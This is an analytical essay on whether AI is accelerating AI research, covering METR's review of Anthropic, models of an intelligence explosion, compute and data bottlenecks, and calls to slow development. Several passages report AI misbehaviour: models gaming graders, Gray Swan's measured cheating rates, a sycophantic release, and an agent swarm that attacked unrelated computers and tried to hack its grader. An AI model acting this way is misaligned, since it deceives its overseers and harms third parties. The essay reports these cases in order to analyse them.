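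Tadepalli uses the formula to dispute the 80% figure. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing power. If labour and research compute both double, progress also doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a log scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half.

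METR excluded the compute used to train models, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used for research, so the exclusion does not address it. The two may disagree mainly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought extra research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still contributed indirectly to the progress made with that compute. But if research compute played a larger role, software progress depends more on hardware and spending than the 80% figure suggests.

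Anthropic's index of research automation showed in August 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and took part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). If Claude had fully taken over 26% of the work and people had put all the time they saved into the rest, output would have risen by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. For output to double, most of the increase would therefore have to come from work that people still lead with Claude's help. Employees also told METR that AI assistance contributes more than fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

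OpenAI credits AI with less of its acceleration than METR does for Anthropic, and attributes only a smaller part of the 2026 fall in loss to automation. The two assessments aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI's covers only pretraining and METR's covers all of Anthropic's gains on well-specified tasks. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics, although pretraining research depends more on experiments.

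METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop this progress within the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in new methods, training compute, experiment compute, or data. It isn't confident in this finding because its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### Redacted evidence

Outsiders can't check much of METR's assessment, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to thezvi, this included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

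McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the full reply, in which McCandlish argues that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up the research, but said it was hard to tell by how much. Anthropic also promised to publish its own analysis.

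In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, to which METR had access. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

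METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A factor of 1.97 is technically below 2, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much lower figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

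### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Both the 1.9-fold estimate and Kaplan's comparisons rest on AECI, which favours tasks with answers that a computer can check. Ordinary work is often less clear-cut. A programmer may have to find out what a customer wants, work around undocumented code and decide when the result is good enough.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws on data from OpenAI and Google about how their own employees use AI. He compares AI's time horizons on benchmarks with those in real work. A time horizon is the length of the tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. At both companies, the horizons were much shorter in real work. Naam argues that this difference makes the best-known forecasts of AI progress badly misleading.

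Naam also finds that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, the length of the internal tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than projections from METR's benchmark or the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers leave out messier tasks because they need ones with a clear pass or fail. If so, software progress measured on benchmarks overstates how much more useful the models have become.

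METR already accounts for part of this criticism. It limits its estimate of a twofold acceleration to well-specified tasks, is unsure how far the estimate extends to broader ones, and says AECI's focus on checkable tasks may lead to overestimation. Naam credits METR with recognising the problem and working on better benchmarks. METR also notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

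The two sets of results can also both be correct. Naam compares real work with forecasts, whereas METR compares Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress. AI could be improving at real tasks twice as fast as a year ago and still fall short of a forecast that assumed even faster growth. Five months is a short period for estimating a trend, particularly if employees give AI harder tasks as it improves. To test whether Anthropic's acceleration extends to ordinary work, researchers would need usage records from before and after October 2025, and Naam notes that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

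## Diminishing returns and the need for computing power

If AI is already speeding up the research that improves AI, progress might keep accelerating even if nobody built another chip. Each improvement would make AI researchers more productive, so they would find the next one sooner. This possibility is called a software-only intelligence explosion. It would not happen if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI's research capacity, or if AI researchers had to wait for chips to test their ideas.

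### The returns parameter r

Most forecasts adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be all the research done so far and A the efficiency of AI software. In its simplest form, the model assumes

A ∝ S^r

The exponent r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. At r = 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/1.5) = 1.59 times as much research as the one before. At r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much.

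Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Whenever software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. The time needed for each doubling, relative to the previous one, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2

The top of the fraction is the growth in the work required, and the bottom is the growth in the AI workforce. The result is 0.79 for r = 1.5 and 1.35 for r = 0.7. If the first doubling takes four months, the next ones take:

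| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Second doubling | 3.2 months | 4.0 months | 5.4 months |
| Third doubling | 2.5 months | 4.0 months | 7.2 months |
| Fourth doubling | 2.0 months | 4.0 months | 9.8 months |
| Total for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 17 months | 40 months | 18 years |

At r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 19 months. Efficiency can't be infinite, so real software would reach some limit first, but the model still implies enormous gains within two years.

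AI would keep improving even if r were below 1. The calculation holds chips fixed, but companies keep buying more. If research input tripled every year and r were 0.7, software efficiency would grow by a factor of about 2.2 (3^0.7) a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. That loop could accelerate progress even if software improvements alone could not.

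### Published estimates of r

Research in most fields gets harder over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors required ever more research. AI researchers have also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between network size and data, as Chinchilla's developers did (Tadepalli, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). An intelligence explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, as long as AI's research capacity grows faster than the difficulty.

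Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input. If efficiency triples in a year while research input grows 2.5-fold, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.2. The method assumes that both have been growing steadily.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill first used the number of published papers to measure research input. Tadepalli collected their results and several others, including estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The ranges are not directly comparable because the researchers calculated them differently.

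| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1 to 4 | Several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly language models |

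Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of it.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's resources. The company's spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year since ChatGPT appeared, and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute counts for two thirds of research input, which is roughly compute's share of research spending, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes r about 0.96, half their estimate from published papers.

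Both measures of research input have gaps. The measure based on papers about language models omits ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a network design from computer vision. The measure based on OpenAI's resources omits the academic research the company builds on. Academic staff and computing probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise the estimate of r.

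Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by the cost of running a finished model, because that determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the threefold yearly gain from *The Price of Progress* and the rest to three measures of training efficiency, which gives an average gain of 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so r is 1.07.

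Small changes in method move this result across the threshold. r is 1.36 when calculated using only the gain in running costs. It falls to 0.80 with the average gain if experiment compute is counted as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI. With Anson Ho's best guess that software improves tenfold a year, r would be 2.7. Forecasts of an explosion therefore depend directly on how fast software improves, which is disputed.

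### More AI researchers or better ones

The simple model treats doubling the number of researchers as equivalent to doubling each researcher's productivity. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that even unlimited copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world.

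Tadepalli's model therefore distinguishes efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, progress eventually depends on the tasks that still need people. Improving capability alone means the company has to spread the same chips across more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both.

Tadepalli estimated the returns to capability from the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR. Since 2023 this length has doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Under the model's assumptions, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The estimated returns are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The 60% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours.

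Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. That figure is not the probability of an explosion, because Tadepalli chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

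The model may also miss some routes to an explosion. It treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, and it excludes full automation of research. Some forecasters expect superhuman research judgement to drive the explosion and nearly full automation to arrive within a few years.

Running many copies could also help less than the simple model assumes. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that extra agents mainly let a company solve more problems at once. Their benefit on harder problems often shrinks quickly and may disappear. If further progress needs rare conceptual breakthroughs, a million copies of the same model might keep finding the same ideas. Naam acknowledges that experimental data on this is limited and that agents may learn to divide problems better.

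### The strength of the feedback loop today

AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback is with people still involved. They multiplied three numbers:

returns to research × increase in research productivity per ECI point × ECI points gained from more effective compute

AI progress accelerates by itself if the product of two numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research, and the proportional gain in research productivity each time effective compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7). One analysis puts the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research input had both roughly tripled each year. It estimates that multiplying effective compute by e adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to accelerate by itself, each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

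From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the researchers estimated an actual increase of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The loop would then be about 60% as strong as it needs to be for the acceleration to sustain itself. They think the loop has been getting stronger, so they do not rule out its reaching that strength soon.

The 15% threshold is as uncertain as the numbers used to calculate it. The rough conversion used earlier for Epoch AI's index, 4 points instead of 6.5, would raise the threshold to 25%. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would be only 7%, so an increase of 9% per point would exceed it.

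In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because improving AI faces diminishing returns at every step. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply a multiple of only about 1.7. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

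### Waiting for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method needs chips to test it. If a company already has more promising ideas than it can test, adding researchers, human or AI, may only lengthen the queue of untested ideas.

Experiments already take up much of the computing at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, and those chips are then unavailable for testing the systems' ideas. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

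This is one reason large gains in researchers' productivity may have only a modest effect on the pace of progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers an estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain in an internal survey. Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up progress only about 1.2-fold.

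How much the shortage of chips matters depends on whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. Two goods are substitutes if one can replace the other, like butter and margarine, and complements if each is useless without the other, like left and right shoes. Researchers could partly substitute for compute by choosing experiments more carefully, but the two would be complements if every good idea eventually needed a test that used a lot of compute.

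Economists describe the difference with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. With labour L and compute K equally important, one common formula is

research output = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Researchers and chips are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. If σ is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, output nearly doubles, and adding even more researchers could never more than double it.

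### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly change.

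In the first version of their analysis, research compute was the number of operations available. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

The second version accounted for the growth of AI models. An experiment that was close to the frontier in 2018 may reveal little about a model trained with thousands of times as much compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided a company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. These experiments had become more expensive, even though each operation had become cheaper. This version gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically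 indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

If computing power and research labor are substitutes, a software-only explosion is possible when r is above 1. If they are complements, the fixed supply of chips would limit research output, and an explosion could occur only if software progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider such acceleration fairly implausible.

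Neither result is strong evidence. The analysis has only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The researchers had to estimate many of the wages and could not separate research staff from other employees. Most importantly, they had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024.

Their estimates of σ depend on the ratio being constant, but not on its value. The assumption also implies that every company could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments, which is the number the second version is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second version's estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

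Ho and Whitfill adjust their estimates using a middle case in which σ equals 1. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input and stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research output by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The effective value of r is then a third of the original, so the original would have to exceed 3 for an explosion. Their central estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63.

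### Replies to the compute objection

Defenders of the explosion argument, including Eth and Davidson, could answer that returns to software research may be high enough to overcome the shortage of compute. Eth and Davidson's range for r goes up to 4, and a third of that is still 1.33. But only values near the top of their range are still high enough after such a large adjustment.

Researchers might also do more with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the case for substituting labour for compute, in which extra labour could go into better ideas, smaller tests and more careful selection of large experiments. If a company can predict the result of a frontier experiment from a test a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many tests. But a fixed advantage like this would not remove the bottleneck unless AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests.

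Judging methods by small tests alone could be difficult, because some methods, such as Muon, help less in larger networks and others help more. A company that relied only on such tests could reject good methods and adopt bad ones.

Some improvements do not require a new model, so researchers can test them on an existing one. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson that Eth reviewed, lists better prompts, better tools, and techniques for running models with less computing power. But such improvements might run out, and it is unclear how much progress they could produce without better pretraining.

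METR found no sign of a compute bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company is still adding chips, so this finding cannot show what would happen if its chip supply stopped growing.

### The time a training run takes

Even with enough chips, a company has to train each new model before it can use it as a researcher. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that if every generation takes a fixed time, such as three months, capabilities cannot become infinite within a finite period, however much each generation improves. That would require the time per generation to shrink toward zero.

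A company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If its methods become twice as efficient, it can train an equally capable model with half the operations, in half the time. But it gives up the more capable model it could have trained in the original time.

Forethought estimates that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled, which corresponds to an r of 1.25. Making training twice as fast as well would take a sixth doubling. Progress would still accelerate, but each doubling of its pace would require about 20% more software improvement.

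The delay could be much longer if AI took over research suddenly, before companies had shortened their training runs. Forethought modelled this case with software initially improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass in the model before capability becomes infinite. The values of r are converted from Forethought's assumptions about how many software doublings it takes to double the pace of improvement.

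| r | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs still take about three months when it begins. Improvements that need no retraining could make it faster. Forethought also assumes that companies can always shorten training by splitting it across enough chips. If they can't, the delay would be longer. Forethought calls the analysis rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

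### Gains that depend on growing compute

Estimates of r may also be too high because companies kept increasing training compute while improving their software. As the experiments with older networks showed, some methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. During a software-only explosion, training runs would stop growing, so these methods would help less than they did in the past.

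The correction could be very large. Tadepalli calculates from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results that methods whose advantage does not depend on scale improved efficiency only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 9% a year. With research staff growing 2.4-fold a year, counting only these methods would give an r of about 0.1.

But this figure leaves out what scale-dependent methods contribute at a fixed scale. For training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, Gundlach estimated improvement by a factor of 1.58 a year, which gives an r of about 0.5. Both figures also leave out post-training.

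Davidson (2026) accepts the objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but argues that its effect is probably small. The size of the error depends on how much training compute grew between the old method and the new one. Gundlach and colleagues compared methods separated by a decade of compute growth. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their latest methods with those from a few months or a year earlier, when their training runs were only somewhat smaller.

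Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, using better methods. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP. The company therefore measures a gain of

10²⁶ / (3×10²⁵) ≈ 3

To remove the effect of growing compute, the company would train a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the 2025 methods would need 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model. The gain at constant compute is then

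(2.5×10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 2.5

Most of the gain remains after this correction, but the change could still affect the forecast. The correction lowers the gain from 3.3 (before rounding) to 2.5, which makes its logarithm about a quarter smaller. If research input stays the same, r falls by the same proportion. An r of 1.89 would fall to about 1.4, still well above the threshold, but an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, below it.

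Davidson's argument is therefore strongest if the original value of r is high. It also depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress. Companies could confirm or refute that guess by publishing the calculation.

### Measurements that would decide between the two sides

AI companies could test the scale-dependence objection by repeating Davidson's comparison each year. They would train small models with their old and new methods, using the same compute as the previous year's best model. An explosion would be more plausible if efficiency at constant compute still grew faster than research input, while the sceptics' case would be much stronger if most of the gain disappeared.

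Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The most useful figure would be how quickly the leading companies are reducing the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance. Existing estimates come mostly from the prices of open models.

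Efficiency figures would not show whether researchers need more chips, because Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and measuring how much each team improves the software. If teams with little compute made nearly as much progress as the others, labour could probably substitute for compute.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well, perhaps by using AI agents instead of more people. A cheaper version would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone helped almost as much as doubling both, compute would not be the main constraint. If it hardly helped, a large workforce of AI researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish.

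Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI agents for their own research. Yearly figures for that spending, and for staff and experiment compute, would show how quickly research input is growing and replace the constant one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

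## Limits from data, human judgement and deliberate restraint

AI models need examples to learn from, and reinforcement learning also needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A shortage of either could slow software progress even at a company with plenty of computing power and researchers. Companies and governments could also slow it on purpose, as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in the autumn of 2026.

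### More data or better learning

A learner is sample-efficient if it needs few examples to become competent. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He argues that they have improved mainly because developers train them on more and better data, and use more computing power to produce it.

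Much of this data comes from experts. Data companies such as Mercor and Surge advertise for people to polish Word files, draft securities filings or write market research. The experts write example answers and grading criteria, and explain how they reached their conclusions. Patel says that each skill requires hundreds of experts or more, and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year.

People learn from far fewer words than frontier models do. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many. The gap shrinks if the comparison includes what people see and hear. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also thinks the brain learns more efficiently, but calls the comparison subtle. Patel replies that people who are blind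 or deaf take in much less sensory data and are just as intelligent.

Larger networks learn more from each example, but in the Chinchilla formula this advantage has a limit. The formula adds one term for limited network size and another for limited text. When developers balance the two, the size term is 0.28 / 0.34 = 0.82 times the text term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so the text term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. Since the text term shrinks in proportion to D^(−0.28), the saving in text would be

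1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5 times

Patel rounds this to 10. Both figures are far smaller than the gap between models and people, so closing that gap would take a different way of learning.

Patel also points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't see its developer's training tricks, so Patel infers that data matters more. This evidence is weak because many tricks are public. For example, DeepSeek published a detailed technical report, and Muon came out of an open contest. Wen and colleagues found that new optimizers reduced the training text larger networks needed by only about a tenth. This supports Patel more directly, though an optimizer is just one part of a training method.

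Poor sample efficiency may not hurt AI companies much. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of conversations. Patel therefore expects AI to be able to do common office tasks, but to have more difficulty with jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems. AI companies hope that automated researchers will find ways to train models on less data.

### How much text is left

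Gu warns in *More learning, less data* that developers are running out of new sources of data for large models. The Chinchilla formula implies that a well-balanced training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 49 trillion tokens. Each fivefold increase in compute, about a year's growth on the recent trend, would multiply the text needed by 2.4.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public text written by people totalled about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. If demand started at 49 trillion tokens and grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach 300 trillion in about two years.

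That calculation assumes that better models need ever larger training runs. However, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run, even with no limit on the speed of its research. The existing supply of text is several times what a run of that size would need.

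Developers can also make new data. Patel describes reinforcement learning as one way to do this, since the model trains on its own correct solutions. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will produce about ten correct solutions in 1,000 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million, 1,000 attempts have only a 0.1% chance of producing even one. Expert examples help because they raise the success rate enough for the process to start.

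This works best for problems that a computer can pose and check easily. A model can attempt a programming exercise thousands of times in a day, whereas negotiating a merger takes months, mostly in private, and the outcome depends on other people. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to slow progress in particular skills than to stop progress overall. METR's finding that Anthropic faces no significant data bottleneck over the next 12 months fits this view, though it rests largely on well-specified tasks.

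### The floor on pretraining loss

Even with unlimited data, a model could not predict text perfectly, because writers make choices that nobody can foresee. The loss therefore has two parts:

loss = unpredictability of the text + the model's avoidable error

Suppose three words can come next, with true probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. A model that knows these probabilities exactly still has an average loss of 1.04. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.10, of which 0.06 is avoidable.

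Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on real text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the measured loss to fall more slowly as models approach that limit, and smaller reductions to produce larger gains in intelligence.

The first half of that prediction follows from the usual scaling formulas. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732 on the company's code. If the lowest achievable loss were 0.60, halving the gap would lower the loss by 0.066, and halving it again would lower it by 0.033. Under the Chinchilla formula, each halving takes about 90 times as much effective compute, so the second halving would be as large an achievement as the first but look half as big on a chart of the loss.

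The second half is a guess based on past models, which gained new abilities as their losses fell. Much depends on which errors remain. A model that gets better at predicting the next step of a proof may have learned some mathematics, but getting better at guessing how programmers name their variables will hardly make it more useful.

### Training on taste

In Patel's *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that reinforcement learning could bring models to expert level, given the right feedback. He thought at the time that researchers had conclusively shown this only in mathematics and competitive programming. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution or run code against tests, so grading a thousand attempts takes very little work.

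No program can check whether a joke is funny or a letter of condolence is too cheerful, so developers use three substitutes. The first is a preference model, such as the reward model behind InstructGPT. The second is a rubric, which splits quality into smaller questions, such as whether a refund email states the amount and thanks the customer, though an email can satisfy every item and still read like a form letter. The third is an AI grader, a language model that scores replies, often with a rubric.

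People's ratings are noisy. Diallo and colleagues found a reliability of 0.24 to 0.43 for a single rater, so replies that one rater scores a point above average would seem only 0.24 to 0.43 points better than average to typical readers.

Systematic mistakes are worse, because a model can learn to exploit them. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a flattering phrase that earns top marks from an AI grader whatever the rest says. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten replies, there is a 1% chance that at least one contains the phrase. With 1,000 replies, the chance is 63%. According to Patel, developers generate hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, and training then makes the highest-scoring behaviour more common. More optimisation can therefore make the replies worse while their scores keep rising.

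Simpler graders have already led to this kind of failure. Pyatkin and colleagues' model was overly literal, and Chang and colleagues' model wrote long sentences full of slang. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was a similar failure in a released product.

Models also exploit checks on ordinary computer tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. The security startup Gray Swan gave AI agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat the scoring instead of doing the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1%. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

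The wide range suggests that developers can greatly reduce reward hacking. But even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that met 100 such opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once, if each were independent. Gray Swan could count the cheating because its scenarios had a clear right way to do the task. A charming reply that fools a grader is harder to identify, since people may disagree about whether it was good.

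### Style compared with mathematics and code

For these reasons, style should improve more slowly than mathematics and code, and the available evidence mostly fits. General capability sped up when developers adopted reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in the growth of METR's task lengths to October 2024. But in Chang and colleagues' tests of GPT models from January 2024 to April 2025, overall steering error barely fell.

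Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is a good example of uneven progress. METR estimated that it could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, twice as long as the previous leader, GPT-5.2, could manage (Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The estimate is imprecise, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. A reviewer in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* thought Opus 4.6 was the best model available but found its prose closer to "AI slop" than that of Opus 4.5, though this is one person's opinion.

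The em dash fits this pattern less well. A program can easily detect one, yet for more than two years ChatGPT kept using them even when users asked it not to. An automatic check makes fast progress possible, but a developer still has to decide to train for it. Style may have improved more slowly partly because companies put more effort into coding.

Like Naam, Lee expects benchmarks to become a worse guide to ordinary work as models take on longer tasks. Longer tests are also expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more.

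### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

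Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but that researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

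In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a complete halt but proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay. At the recent frontier pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress equals about 1.6 points.

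### Which quantity to limit

A deliberate slowdown needs a measurable limit. Laws in California and New York apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026. Software progress weakens any fixed compute threshold. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, then in about 15 months a developer will need only 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

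OpenAI's Pachocki proposed limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to pass the first limit until they had reached a specific safety goal, such as developing a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, added the broader aim of limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, OpenAI thinks even a perfectly aligned system could end up outside human control.

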